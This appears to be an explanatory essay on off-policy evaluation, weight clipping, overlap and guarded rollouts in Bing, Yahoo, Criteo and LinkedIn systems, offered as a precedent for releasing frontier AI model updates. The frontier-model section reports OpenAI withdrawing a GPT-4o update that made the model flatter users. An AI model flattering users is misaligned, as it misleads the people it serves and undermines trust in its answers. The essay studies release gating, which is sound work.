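# Counterfactual evaluation and guarded rollouts in recommender and advertising systems as a precedent for releasing frontier AI models

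## Release decisions in advertising, recommendation and AI models

Companies that run search engines, shopping sites and social networks constantly change the software that picks their ads and recommendations. LinkedIn alone ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, according to *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018). Companies commonly decide in two steps whether to release a change to everyone. Engineers first use stored records to estimate how the new version would have done had it been running at the time (counterfactual evaluation). Then they give it to a small share of users, watch the results, and either widen the release or withdraw it (a guarded rollout). Developers of large AI models face a similar decision whenever they update a chatbot, and they have started to use similar tools. How far the commercial record justifies confidence in those tools for AI models depends on what exactly the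 tools do.

### A search page choosing an ad

Suppose someone searches for "car insurance" and two insurers want the top spot on the results page. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes how Microsoft's search engine Bing chose between competing ads. A statistical model estimates how likely the user is to click each ad, and the engine multiplies that estimate by the advertiser's bid. If insurer A bids $2.00 with an estimated click probability of 5%, its score is 10 cents. If insurer B bids $1.50 with 8%, its score is 12 cents, so B gets the spot. If the user clicks, B pays the smallest bid that would still have won, here $1.25.

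The context is the query and any other information the engine has, such as the user, the date and the time. The action is the ad it shows, and the outcome is whether the user clicks. A policy is the rule that picks an action for each context. The rule may involve chance, and an action's propensity is the probability with which the policy chose it. The log is the stored list of contexts, actions and outcomes, and the logging policy is the policy that was running when the engine recorded them. A candidate is a new policy being considered for release, and a release gate is any point where it has to pass before it reaches more users.

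### Why the log does not give the answer directly

Suppose the candidate is a new click model that predicts a 7% chance of a click on insurer A's ad. A's score rises to 14 cents and A takes the spot. The log doesn't show whether the user would have clicked A's ad, because it records an outcome only for the ad the engine displayed, which was B's.

Much routine testing ignores this problem. Engineers hide part of the log from a recommender and score it on how well it predicts what people clicked. The essay *Counterfactual Evaluation for Recommendation Systems* objects that customers can only interact with items they see. The test therefore measures how well the new recommendations fit old behaviour, but the company wants to know how people would respond to them. A new recommender gets no credit for good recommendations that the old system never showed.

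Analyzing only the ads that users saw can also mislead. Bottou and colleagues examined whether the click model for the second ad on a page should account for the top ad's attractiveness. From three hours of Bing traffic, they drew 2,000 pages where the model gave the top ad less than a 15% chance of a click and 2,000 where it gave 15% or more, then counted clicks on the second ad.

| Estimate for the top ad | Clicks on second ad, all pages | Pages with a low estimate for the second ad | Pages with a high estimate for the second ad |
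|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 6.2% (124 of 2,000) | 5.1% (92 of 1,823) | 18.1% (32 of 176) |
| 15% or above | 7.5% (149 of 2,000) | 4.8% (71 of 1,500) | 15.6% (78 of 500) |

Overall, the second ad is clicked more often when the top ad is attractive. But when the pages are split by the second ad's own estimated click rate, it is clicked less often under an attractive top ad, whether that rate is high or low. The totals show the opposite because a quarter of the pages with an attractive top ad also had a second ad with a high estimated click rate, against about 9% of the others. With the same mix of second ads in both sets of pages, the second ad's click rate would be roughly 6.6% when the top ad is attractive and 7.3% when it is weak.

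Bottou and colleagues think the most likely cause is the user's purpose in searching. Someone who wants to buy something clicks more on every ad, so clicks on the two ads rise and fall together even if neither ad helps the other. Statisticians call a hidden common cause a confounder, and the reversal Simpson's paradox. In the standard medical example, a kidney-stone treatment did worse on both small and large stones but had the better overall success rate (83% against 78%) because doctors had mostly given it to patients with small stones. The Bing counts are small, and none of the three gaps in the table is large enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level, so the table is more useful as an illustration of the paradox than as evidence about ads.

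If the split figures are right, the new click model would be more accurate but would give lower estimates for second ads on commercial searches. More of those ads would miss the minimum score for the prominent positions and drop into the sidebar, where fewer people notice them. Bing would probably lose clicks and money by adopting the more accurate model. Another confounder, which nobody thought to split the data by, could overturn all of this, and the paper concludes that such data is too complex to make sense of.

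Their remedy is to let chance decide which ad a user sees, so that the user's intentions cannot influence the choice. A company can randomise in a live test, or it can add a little randomness to everyday operation and reweight the resulting log, giving each logged outcome the weight it would have had under the candidate system. A different technique, rerunning, feeds logged inputs to the candidate and scores its outputs. This works for an image classifier, where the correct labels are known, but not for clicks, because, as Bottou and colleagues point out, we don't know enough about how users work to calculate their responses.

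### From offline estimate to full release

Companies use offline estimates to eliminate weak candidates before testing the rest on real users. Bottou and colleagues explain that live tests alone are impractical because engineers must first build the change completely, a test on the ad system typically takes a couple of months, and traffic is limited. Live tests also expose real users to any bad candidates.

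Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a recent version of this stage. Uber requires a backtest on historical data for every model. Many models then go through a shadow run, in which the candidate receives the same live requests as the current version, but users get only the current version's answers. A live stage follows because models that do well offline can still fail when the incoming data drift or a connection to another system breaks.

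The small live test is usually an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the current version or the candidate. Holidays and competitors' moves affect both groups, so a difference too large to be chance must come from the change. Teams track a main metric and guardrail metrics, which must not worsen by more than a set margin even if the main metric improves.

*Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019) compares randomized A/B tests with the older practice of releasing software in rings, first to employees, then to volunteers, then to everyone. Comparing a metric before and after a release within a ring reliably detects only changes of about 10% or more, whereas an A/B test can often detect changes below 1%. Volunteers also differ from the general public. However, they asked for early versions and send useful complaints, while an A/B test on the general public exposes people to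 bugs they never signed up for. Microsoft combined the two methods by running an A/B test inside each ring.

If the small test goes well, the company raises the candidate's share in planned steps, called a ramp. Kohavi, Tang and Xu (2020) recommend ramps in their textbook to control unknown launch risks, and Li, Mao and Bojinov describe the whole process as a sequence of growing A/B tests that ends in full deployment or withdrawal. LinkedIn's usual steps were 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50% of users. The smaller steps limit damage, while the 50% step allows the most precise measurement. If a share *q* of users gets the candidate, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is smallest when *q* is one half and about five times as large at 5%. A team that sees nothing alarming at 5% has therefore learned little beyond the absence of a disaster.

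Xu and colleagues advise staying at 50% for at least a week, since a single day's data over-represents heavy users. Some teams then pause briefly at, say, 75% to check that the servers can handle the load before going to 100%. The average LinkedIn experiment took four ramps of about six days each.

Some releases include a long-running comparison group. LinkedIn would keep perhaps 5% of users on the old version, usually for more than a month, to see whether the measured effect lasted. Xu and colleagues treat this as optional and complain that, in practice, most such groups end without anyone having learned anything.

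At any stage the company can order a rollback, which returns users to the previous version. Uber does this automatically when error rates, response times or processor load cross a threshold. A model that ran smoothly but predicted poorly would not cross any of these thresholds, and Uber monitors predictions separately.

### Updates to frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier model update is any new version of one, from a small behaviour change to a new generation. The terms used for the search page also apply here. The model is the policy, the conversation so far is the context, the reply is the action, and the outcome is whatever the company measures afterwards, such as a thumbs-up or another model's rating of the reply.

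OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how one developer handled incremental updates. The company wrote it after withdrawing an update that had caused GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, to flatter users. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to change its personality and helpfulness. For each, engineers retrained the model using example answers and reward signals that score its replies. They often tested many small adjustments separately, then combined them into a single candidate.

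That candidate faced several kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations ran it through sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI treated the scores as a proxy for usefulness.
- Experts spent time talking to it, to catch what the automated tests had missed. Staff called these sessions "vibe checks".
- Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Tests for hallucination and deception served more to track progress. Potentially frontier models also faced tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or bioweapons, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour.
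- A small A/B test came last, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as its metrics.

The order is close to the commercial one, but the 2025 list lacks an offline estimate based on a representative sample of past use. OpenAI has since added one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having the candidate model write a new one. The accompanying paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents the method as a counterfactual intervention on a deployed learning system, just as Bottou and colleagues had treated a change to Bing's ad engine.

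The sequence also now starts earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release, including sandboxes to contain models during research. The commercial sequence has no such research stage because an ad ranker is not expected to cause harm before it is deployed.

### The argument from precedent

Advertising and recommendation companies have made many changes by first estimating their effects and then releasing them gradually, and the mistakes are usually tolerable. According to the argument from precedent, AI developers can release model updates the same way with similar confidence. This argument has six premises.

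1. Records of past use can show how a candidate will behave. For ads this takes reweighting and some randomness in the log. For a chatbot, rerunning will do when the thing to measure is the reply itself, though OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000.

2. A small guarded rollout catches what the records miss. Where this holds, a poor offline estimate costs little beyond wasted effort. The rollout has to be large enough, and its metrics good enough, to register the problem.

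3. The measured outcomes stand for what matters. Bottou and colleagues warn that a search engine can easily raise revenue at the expense of users and advertisers, so they also track proxy metrics for satisfaction, such as human ratings of how relevant the ads are. Thumbs-up ratings are a proxy metric too.

4. Effects stay within the test group and the test period. Bottou and colleagues call this an isolation assumption and say that it is only true up to a point. Each page of ads slightly changes how willing people are to come back, and the sum becomes measurable after a few weeks. Advertisers adjust their bids, and the new clicks become training data for later models. Randomly splitting users and advertisers at the same time is, they think, probably impossible.

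5. Harm appears at small scale and can be undone. LinkedIn relied on this quite openly. Its ramping algorithm accepted up to a 20% chance of passing a change whose risk was over the limit, on the grounds that the company could spot bad experiments quickly. OpenAI needed about 24 hours for the full rollback of its GPT-4o update, but a rollback restores the old model and does not reverse what people did on the new one's advice.

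6. A bad result stops the release. The other five are of no use without this one, and it depends on who decides and what a delay would cost them. In May 2025 OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra which, in the words of its head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. One company stopping itself once is thin evidence of how reliably that will happen.

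## Estimating a new policy from an old policy's log

The first premise of the argument from precedent is that records of past use can show how a candidate will behave. For ads, engineers can estimate this with fairly simple arithmetic, provided the old policy made some of its choices at random.

### The inverse propensity estimate

Write *x* for the context, *a* for the action and *r* for the outcome, which is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Let *p*₀(*a* | *x*) be the propensity, and let *p*(*a* | *x*) be the probability that the candidate would take the same action. In a given context, the candidate's expected outcome is the sum, over all actions, of

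*p*(*a* | *x*) × (average outcome of *a* in *x*).

Multiplying and dividing by the propensity changes nothing:

*p*₀(*a* | *x*) × [*p*(*a* | *x*) / *p*₀(*a* | *x*)] × (average outcome of *a* in *x*).

The first factor is now the rate at which the old policy took the action, which is also the rate at which the action turns up in the log. A plain average over logged events therefore takes care of it, and the ratio in square brackets becomes a weight on each event:

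estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *w* *r*, where *w* = *p*(*a* | *x*) / *p*₀(*a* | *x*).

The sum runs over the *n* logged events. Statisticians call this the inverse propensity estimate.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 page views. The old policy showed ad A 80% of the time and ad B 20%, and the new policy would show A 30% of the time and B 70%.

| | Views | Clicks | Weight | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
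| Ad A | 800 | 40 | 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 | 15 |
| Ad B | 200 | 16 | 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5 | 56 |

The weighted clicks add up to 71, so the candidate's estimated click rate is 7.1%, compared with 5.6% for the old policy. With only two ads, the same estimate can be calculated without weights by mixing A's 5% click rate and B's 8% click rate in a 30/70 ratio. In a real log, nearly every context is different and the propensities change from page to page, so there is no table of click rates to mix, but the weighted sum still works.

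The method works only if the engineers know the propensities. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), the logging policy stores each propensity with its event. At the advertising company Criteo, the system filled a banner with up to six products by drawing them one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their scores. In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) calculated the propensity of a whole banner by multiplying the probabilities of the successive draws. They also suggest checking the propensities by averaging the weights, which should come to about 1 for any candidate policy if the propensities are right. In the example, the average is (800 × 0.375 + 200 × 3.5) / 1,000 = 1.

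The old policy must also have really chosen at random, or B's 8% might partly reflect the kind of people who saw it. It must have had some chance of taking every action that the candidate may take, because weighting can't recover the click rate of an ad that nobody saw.

Even when all of this holds, the estimate can be noisy. B's 16 clicks supply 56 of the 71 weighted clicks, so a few more or fewer clicks on B would change the result a lot. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is about 1.4 percentage points, twice the standard error of the old policy's observed 5.6%. The candidate's 95% interval runs from about 4.4% to 9.8%, and the old policy's rate is well inside it.

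### Yahoo's random log

The easiest log to use comes from a policy that chooses uniformly at random. Yahoo had such a log in 2009 because, for some visitors, it picked the featured news story on its front page at random from a pool of about 20. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) introduced a way to score other policies on this log, and *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) tested it against live traffic.

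A program goes through the log and computes which story the candidate would have shown at each visit. If that story matches the one the visitor saw, the program keeps the event and its outcome. Otherwise it discards the event. The candidate's score is the click rate on the remaining events. This method is called "replay", but every outcome in the score is a real visitor's recorded reaction, not the result of rerunning the visit.

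With *K* stories in the pool, the program keeps each event with probability 1/*K*, whoever the visitor was and whatever the candidate chose. The kept events are therefore a fair sample of visits. The program can also score an algorithm that learns as it goes, by adding only the kept events to the algorithm's history. Li and colleagues prove that any history is then exactly as likely as it would have been on the live site. But with 20 stories, the program keeps only about 2 million events from a log of 40 million.

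For the live comparison, Li and colleagues took the stories that Yahoo's regular policy had served over ten days in November 2009, when it updated its top story every five minutes, and scored the same choices on the random log. They counted repeated views of a story as one, because visitors under the regular policy kept seeing the same top story, which presumably made them less likely to click on it. With this correction, the estimated daily click rates were very close to the live ones.

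Algorithms that learn were harder to check because Yahoo's editors applied rules that the log did not record, such as forcing a story to appear during certain hours. These rules changed live click rates by a factor that varied from day to day. Li and colleagues therefore divided each algorithm's offline click rate by its live one and compared these ratios between algorithms. If the rules distort all algorithms equally, a plot of one algorithm's daily ratios against another's should have a slope near 1. The slope was 1.019 when they compared a simple algorithm with one that grouped users by age and gender, and 1.113 when they compared the simple algorithm with a fully personalised one.

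They conclude that the method compares algorithms reliably. The second slope is less reassuring than the first, though, because it suggests that the offline comparison could be off by about a tenth. An improvement smaller than that might not appear on the live site.

### Keeping large weights in check

Most companies will not fill a prominent position at random for long. Their logs come from policies that strongly favor some items, so the weights are very unequal. If the old policy showed an ad once in 1,000 views and the candidate would show it half the time, each click on that ad counts as 500 clicks. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* points out that the variance of the plain estimate has no upper limit, because propensities can be arbitrarily close to zero.

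One remedy is to clip the weights. Bottou and colleagues choose a maximum *R* and set every weight above it to zero:

clipped estimate = (1/*n*) Σ *w*′ *r*, where *w*′ = *w* if *w* < *R*, and 0 otherwise.

They got consistent results with *R* equal to the fifth-largest weight in the data. Another version reduces large weights to *R* instead of removing them. In the two-ad example with *R* = 3, removing large weights would eliminate ad B and give an estimate of 1.5%, while reducing them would give 6.3%. On a large log, either version should affect only a few events. Clipping replaces a large random error with a systematic one. If outcomes cannot be negative, clipping can only lower the estimate, so the engineers know the direction of the error.

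A second remedy divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of events:

self-normalised estimate = Σ *w* *r* / Σ *w*.

Suppose the old policy in the example had, by chance, shown B 220 times instead of 200, with 18 clicks, and A 780 times, with 39 clicks. The two ads' click rates have barely changed, but the plain estimate rises to 7.8% because B's heavily weighted views are over-represented. The weights now average 1.06, and dividing by that average brings the estimate back to 7.3%. Yahoo's method does the same when it divides by the number of surviving events. Dividing this way introduces a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows.

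But an average weight below 1 may also arise because the candidate takes actions that the log lacks. Dividing by that average then scales up the rest of the log as if the missing actions performed equally well. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes how an algorithm that searches for the policy with the best self-normalised score can improve the score just by moving the policy away from the data.

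A recent result favours a small variation. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, study an estimate that subtracts a constant *b* from every outcome before weighting and adds it back afterwards:

*b* + (1/*n*) Σ *w* (*r* − *b*).

They prove that, on a large log, self-normalising is equivalent to setting *b* to the candidate's true average outcome. They also give a formula for the best constant, which is usually different. In the two-ad example, the best constant is about 8.4% instead of 7.1%, but using it brings a negligible gain. They expect larger gains when the candidate differs a lot from the old policy, and still consider self-normalising a convenient default for very small logs.

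### Adding a prediction model

Engineers can also train a model to predict the outcome of any action in any context, and average its predictions for the actions that the candidate would take. The result has little random error but inherits whatever the model gets wrong. The doubly robust estimate starts from this average and uses the log to correct it:

doubly robust estimate = (1/*n*) Σ [*m* + *w* (*r* − *q*)].

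*q* is the model's prediction for the logged action, and *m* is its average prediction for the candidate's choices in the same context. Suppose a rather poor model predicts a 4% click rate for A and 9% for B. Its forecast for the candidate is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 9% = 7.5%. In the original log, A received 8 more clicks than the model predicted and B received 2 fewer. After weighting, these errors add up to 3 − 7 = −4 clicks per 1,000 views, which brings the estimate back to 7.1%. In the unlucky log, the doubly robust estimate is 7.2%, compared with 7.8% for the plain estimate.

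In *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, Dudík, Langford and Li (2011) explain that the estimate is called doubly robust because its bias is zero if either the model or the propensities are correct. The bias is the average product of the model's error and the relative error in the propensities. If the model is one percentage point too high everywhere and the propensities are off by 10%, the bias is a tenth of a percentage point.

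They tested this on nine public classification datasets, where they could compute a classifier's true error rate and check the estimates against it. For each example they revealed the result for one random label, and they repeated the experiment 500 times. Estimates from the model alone were badly biased. Both weighted estimates were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had smaller errors than the plain one.

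According to their variance formulas, a model can also add noise if its errors are larger than the click rates themselves. No model can predict whether one particular person will click. In the two-ad example, that randomness accounts for about 94% of the variance, so even a perfect model of click rates would narrow the interval by only about 3%. *A comparative study of counterfactual estimators* (Nedelec, Le Roux and Perchet, 2017) similarly finds the plain estimate close to optimal when outcomes vary a lot around their average, as rare clicks do. More refined formulas help most when outcomes are fairly predictable and the weights are the main source of noise.

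Bottou and colleagues use the same technique in Bing's ad system, with a predictor that runs the auction and simulates the clicks. For comparing two candidates, they also suggest a simpler predictor based only on the time of day. Clicks on Bing vary far more between hours of the day than between versions of the ad engine, so subtracting this prediction from both candidates' results removes much of the variation. The prediction cancels out when the engineers take the difference between the two.

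### Too little data or too little exploration

An estimate can be poor because the log is short, or because the old policy rarely took the actions the new policy would take. These problems have different remedies, so Bottou and colleagues compute a separate confidence interval for each.

Suppose the candidate in the example would show A 30% of the time, B 60%, and a new ad C 10%. The old policy never showed C. The weights are now 0.375 for A and 3 for B, and the plain estimate is 6.3%. But the weights average only 0.9, because the log has nothing to offer about a tenth of the candidate's page views. If nobody ever clicked on C, the true rate would be 6.3%. If everybody did, it would be 16.3%. In general, with *M* as the largest possible outcome and *W* as the average clipped weight,

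clipped average ≤ true average ≤ clipped average + *M*(1 − *W*).

Bottou and colleagues call the interval for this gap the inner interval. It also counts events with clipped weights as unexplored, so it covers the error that clipping introduces.

The outer interval covers ordinary chance variation in the log. In the example it is about 6.3% plus or minus 2.4 points, which makes the combined range roughly 4% to 19%. If the outer interval is wide, the engineers should keep the experiment running as it is. More data of the same kind will not narrow a wide inner interval, so in that case they should change the experiment so that the system sometimes shows C. Prior knowledge may also narrow the range. If the engineers are sure that no ad gets clicked more than 30% of the time, the ten-point gap shrinks to three points.

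The self-normalised estimate for the same log is 7.0%, with no sign that anything is missing. Bottou and colleagues reject self-normalising for this reason.

### The Bing reserve-price experiment

Bottou and colleagues tried the method on Bing's reserves, the minimum scores ads needed to appear in the prominent positions (the mainline). They wanted to know how many mainline ads, clicks and dollars Bing would have had per page if it had multiplied all these reserves by a constant, ignoring how users and advertisers might have reacted to the change.

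For each page in the experiment, the engine multiplied the mainline reserves by a random number. These multipliers followed a log-normal distribution with a mean of 1, and 95% of them lay between 0.52 and 1.74. To match the assumption about reactions, Bottou and colleagues assigned page views to the experiment at random, regardless of the user, so one person's pages would generally mix different settings. They collected 22 million pages over five consecutive weeks.

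To estimate the effect of 10% higher reserves, they weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under a distribution with a 10% higher mean, divided by its density under the distribution the engine had used. They repeated this for a range of changes. The inner intervals widened sharply once the hypothetical reserves left the range the experiment had explored. Revenue was noisier than clicks or ad counts because a few very competitive queries command high prices.

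During the same five weeks, an equally large share of traffic ran with reserves about 18% lower, which allowed a direct check of one of the estimates. The live measurements of all three quantities closely matched the estimated values.

This is good evidence that the method works, but an 18% cut was not a severe test. A common rule of thumb estimates how many ordinary observations a log is equivalent to by dividing the number of events by the average squared weight. By that rule, the 22 million pages were equivalent to about 14 million ordinary observations for an 18% cut, but would have been equivalent to only about 100,000 for a 50% cut.

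Bottou and colleagues also measured the effect of the randomness by running the unmodified system on another share of traffic. Randomising caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of mainline ads per page. The differences in clicks and revenue were not significant. However, the harm from randomising depends on the application. Lefortier and colleagues could shuffle the products in Criteo's banners quite aggressively, and they remark that this kind of exploration does much more harm in web search.

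Engineers can also use the same log to estimate what would have happened with different reserves for different kinds of query, or with less randomness, which helps them plan the next experiment. An A/B test would need a separate group of users for each version. But each additional quantity the engine randomises requires more data, so engineers can't explore everything at once.

Knowing how the system works can let analysts accurately evaluate a wider range of policies from the same log. Users see the ads on the page but not the scores or reserves behind them, and many different multipliers would have produced the same page. Bottou and colleagues therefore recomputed the weights from the probability of the whole set of displayed ads. If the candidate had a 34% chance of producing the page a user saw, and the randomised system had a 22% chance, the weight is 34/22, or about 1.5, regardless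 of which multiplier the engine drew. If no ad was eligible for a page, the reserve made no difference and the weight is exactly 1. This change alone considerably widened the range of reserves for which they could make accurate estimates. To estimate revenue, they also had to include the prices of the clicked ads, since prices depend on the hidden scores.

### From a lower bound to a release gate

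Because the estimate is uncertain, a cautious rule is to release a candidate policy only if the lower end of its interval beats the old policy. In the original two-ad example, the candidate's estimated click rate is 7.1%, compared with 5.6% for the old policy, but its lower 95% bound is about 4.8%, so it fails. If the click rates stayed the same, the log would need roughly 2,400 views for the candidate to pass.

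Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed such a bound for systems that make a sequence of decisions about the same person. The weight for a sequence is the product of the weights for its steps, so it can become enormous. They calculate the weighted outcome of each sequence, reduce any value above a limit *c* to *c*, and call the result *Y*. If *s*² is the variance of *Y* in the log, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the candidate's true average is no lower than

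mean of *Y* − √(2 *s*² ln(2/*δ*) / *n*) − 7*c* ln(2/*δ*) / (3(*n* − 1)).

The first deduction covers ordinary variation, and the second covers rare, very large values that may be missing from the log. Lowering *c* shrinks the second deduction but also lowers the mean of *Y*, so they use a twentieth of the data to choose *c* and the rest to compute the bound.

The lower bound depends heavily on the formula used to calculate it. In a standard test problem where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, 100,000 sequences gave an average weighted outcome of 0.191, and the true value had to lie between 0 and 1. The paper's formula gave a lower bound of 0.154. A textbook inequality that depends on the largest conceivable weighted outcome gave about minus 5.8 million, which is valid but useless.

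Their commercial example used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. For each visitor, the policy chose between two classes of ads up to 20 times in succession. The old policy averaged about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086, roughly 12% more. After 2 million simulated visitors, the 95% lower bound on the new policy's average was 0.077, just above the old policy's average. Thomas and colleagues thought that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching, so they collected data from 3 million more simulated visitors. The bound rose to 0.0803, about 5% above the old policy's average.

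The real site had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so 2 million is perhaps a week's traffic. A company of this size can collect that much, but it is a lot of data to show only that a clearly better policy is better. The simulated visitors also behaved the same way before and after the switch. The bound accounts for chance errors in the log, but not for changes in real visitors' habits.

A 95% bound can be wrong 5% of the time, which becomes a problem when engineers try many candidates on one log. If they test 100 policies that are all slightly worse than the old one, a few may pass by luck. Bottou and colleagues therefore require higher confidence for each candidate as the number of candidates grows. They also recommend choosing between settings by the lower end of the inner interval instead of the estimate. Otherwise, an automatic search tends to pick a setting that looks excellent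 only because the log barely covers it.

The lower bound of Thomas and colleagues remains valid when the candidate takes actions that the log lacks, because the missing outcomes count as zero and real clicks could only raise the total. If the outcome is a complaint or some other harm, counting the missing outcomes as zero can understate the harm. A gate for a guardrail metric therefore has to use the upper end of the interval. In the example with the new ad C, the engineers would have to allow for a complaint on every view of C, which adds ten percentage points to the complaint rate. Hardly any candidate would pass such a guardrail unless the old policy also took nearly all of the candidate's actions reasonably often.

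## Overlap between the log and the candidate

Overlap is the extent to which the logging policy took the actions the candidate would take. Reweighting can use only the actions in the log, so when overlap is too low, even a long log gives a poor estimate.

The two ads from the previous section have click rates of 5% for A and 8% for B. If the old policy had shown B on 1% of page views instead of 20%, a log of 1,000 views would hold about 10 views of B. The candidate would show B 70% of the time, so each of those views would have a weight of 70, and one click on B would move the estimate by 70/1,000, or 7 percentage points. The estimate would be about 1.5% with no clicks on B, 8.5% with one, and 15.5% with two, while the true rate is 7.1%. Ten views of B would produce no clicks about 43% of the time.

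### Effective sample size

Engineers commonly measure this problem by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted events that would give about the same precision:

ESS = (Σ *w*)² / Σ *w*²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of events. A few very large weights reduce it. In the original example, where the old policy showed B 20% of the time, the 1,000 views have an effective sample size of about 390. If the old policy had shown B 1% of the time, it would be about 20. The rule of thumb applied earlier to Bing's reserve prices is the same formula for weights that average 1.

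The formula can miss poor overlap because it uses only the events in the log. Suppose the old policy showed B once in 10,000 views. A log of 1,000 views probably contains no B. Every event is then a view of A with the same weight, so the effective sample size is 1,000, the maximum, although the log holds no information about 70% of the candidate's choices. The only sign of the problem is an average weight of 0.3 instead of 1, and self-normalising removes that sign.

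Making the logging policy more random does not necessarily add much overlap. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) tested this on simulated logs built from five datasets, two of them marketing trials. The candidate policy gave an offer to the highest-scoring customers. When the logging policy used the candidate's own scores, making it much less random lowered the median effective sample size only from 56% of the log to 52%. When the logging policy's choices disagreed with the candidate's, the median fell to 19%, and plain reweighting failed in up to 32% of settings, compared with 8% when they agreed. No weight in this benchmark could exceed 50, so reweighting can fail even without very large weights.

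Effective sample size separated risky logs from safe ones fairly well when Li compared different logging policies, but it ranked candidates poorly on a single log, which is usually all a company has.

### Criteo's banners

Overlap shrinks fast when an action has several parts. Criteo's banners held up to six products, and there are about 860 billion ways to arrange six products out of 100. The ratios at each position multiply, so if the candidate is 7,000 times as likely as the old policy to pick the product shown at each of six positions, the weight exceeds 10²³.

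Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, took one A/B test that Criteo had run in production and looked for a cap on the weights that would have made the log usable. They usually want to detect an improvement of 1%, so both the variance and the possible bias had to be below that level. Keeping the variance that low required a cap below about 10², but keeping the bias that low required a cap above 10²³, a gap too large for any amount of extra traffic to close.

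The larger figure is a worst case because, like the inner interval in the previous section, it allows for the best possible outcome from every banner with a weight above the cap. The real shortfall is smaller if those banners perform badly. But the candidate would show these banners much more often than the old policy did, and the company built the candidate hoping they would perform well. Capping therefore underestimates a candidate most when its changes are good.

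The remedy in Gilotte and colleagues is to estimate the missing part instead of counting it as zero. The simplest version self-normalises the capped weights, which treats the capped banners as if they performed like the rest. They give an invented example where this goes wrong:

| | Registered customers | Unknown customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of displays | 10% | 90% |
| Average outcome, old policy | 10 | 1 |
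| Average outcome, candidate | 12 | 1 |
| Share of the candidate's weight left after capping | 70% | 100% |

The old policy averages 1.9 and the candidate 2.1. The estimate for the candidate is (0.1 × 0.7 × 12 + 0.9 × 1) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9), or about 1.8, so the better policy looks worse. Capping reduced the weight of registered customers only, and the division replaced the missing weight with the average across all the remaining weight. If the engineers make the correction separately for each type of customer, the estimate for registered customers is 12 and the overall estimate is 2.1, which is correct.

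One of their new estimators does this for groups of displays with similar predicted value, and another corrects each display separately. For every logged display that led to a click, a program samples banners that the candidate might have shown the same user, works out what share of their weight would remain after capping, and divides by that share. It can skip displays without clicks because they add nothing to the total, which saves most of the computation.

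The estimators, with a cap of 100, were then compared with the results of 39 past A/B tests covering a few hundred billion recommendations. Precision here is the share of candidates approved offline that proved better in the live test.

| Estimator | Correlation with live results | Precision | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped only | −0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Corrected overall | 0.24 | 0.47 | 33% |
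| Corrected by group | 0.36 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Corrected by display | 0.49 | 0.56 | 16% |

With only 39 tests, these figures have wide margins of error (0.13 either way for the best correlation), but they fall in the order the theory predicts. Several of the tests involved changes much like the one in the invented example.

Even the best estimator was wrong about nearly half of the candidates it approved. Gilotte and colleagues worry less about these errors than about missed improvements, because a wrongly approved candidate only wastes the time of an A/B test, while the company never gets the benefit of a wrongly rejected one. That preference is sensible when the live test after the filter can do little harm. Wrong approvals would matter much more if the live test itself could hurt people.

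### Systems without usable propensities

Criteo at least knew its propensities, but many companies don't. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) explains that large systems often rank items without any randomness, because choosing randomly among so many items is inefficient and risky. The propensity is then 1 for the ranking a user saw and 0 for every other ranking.

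Another problem is that companies running ad systems with several stages typically don't log the probability that a given ad is shown, and that probability may not even be well defined. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's ad delivery, in which auctions, filters, caching, audience targeting and business rules can all change what the ranking model proposed, and the mix of policies in production changes over time.

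Engineers can estimate propensities from the log, but doing so did more harm than anything else in Li's benchmark. This raised the share of settings where plain reweighting failed from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, depending on the propensity model. With the worst model, effective sample size was misleading because it was higher where the estimates were worse. Doubly robust estimates barely changed.

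Recent methods replace the missing randomness with another source of variation or with an assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* uses variation in user behaviour. Even if the ranking is fixed, a user may look at and click any item in it with some probability, so the log contains varied outcomes for the items in the list, but none for items that were never listed.

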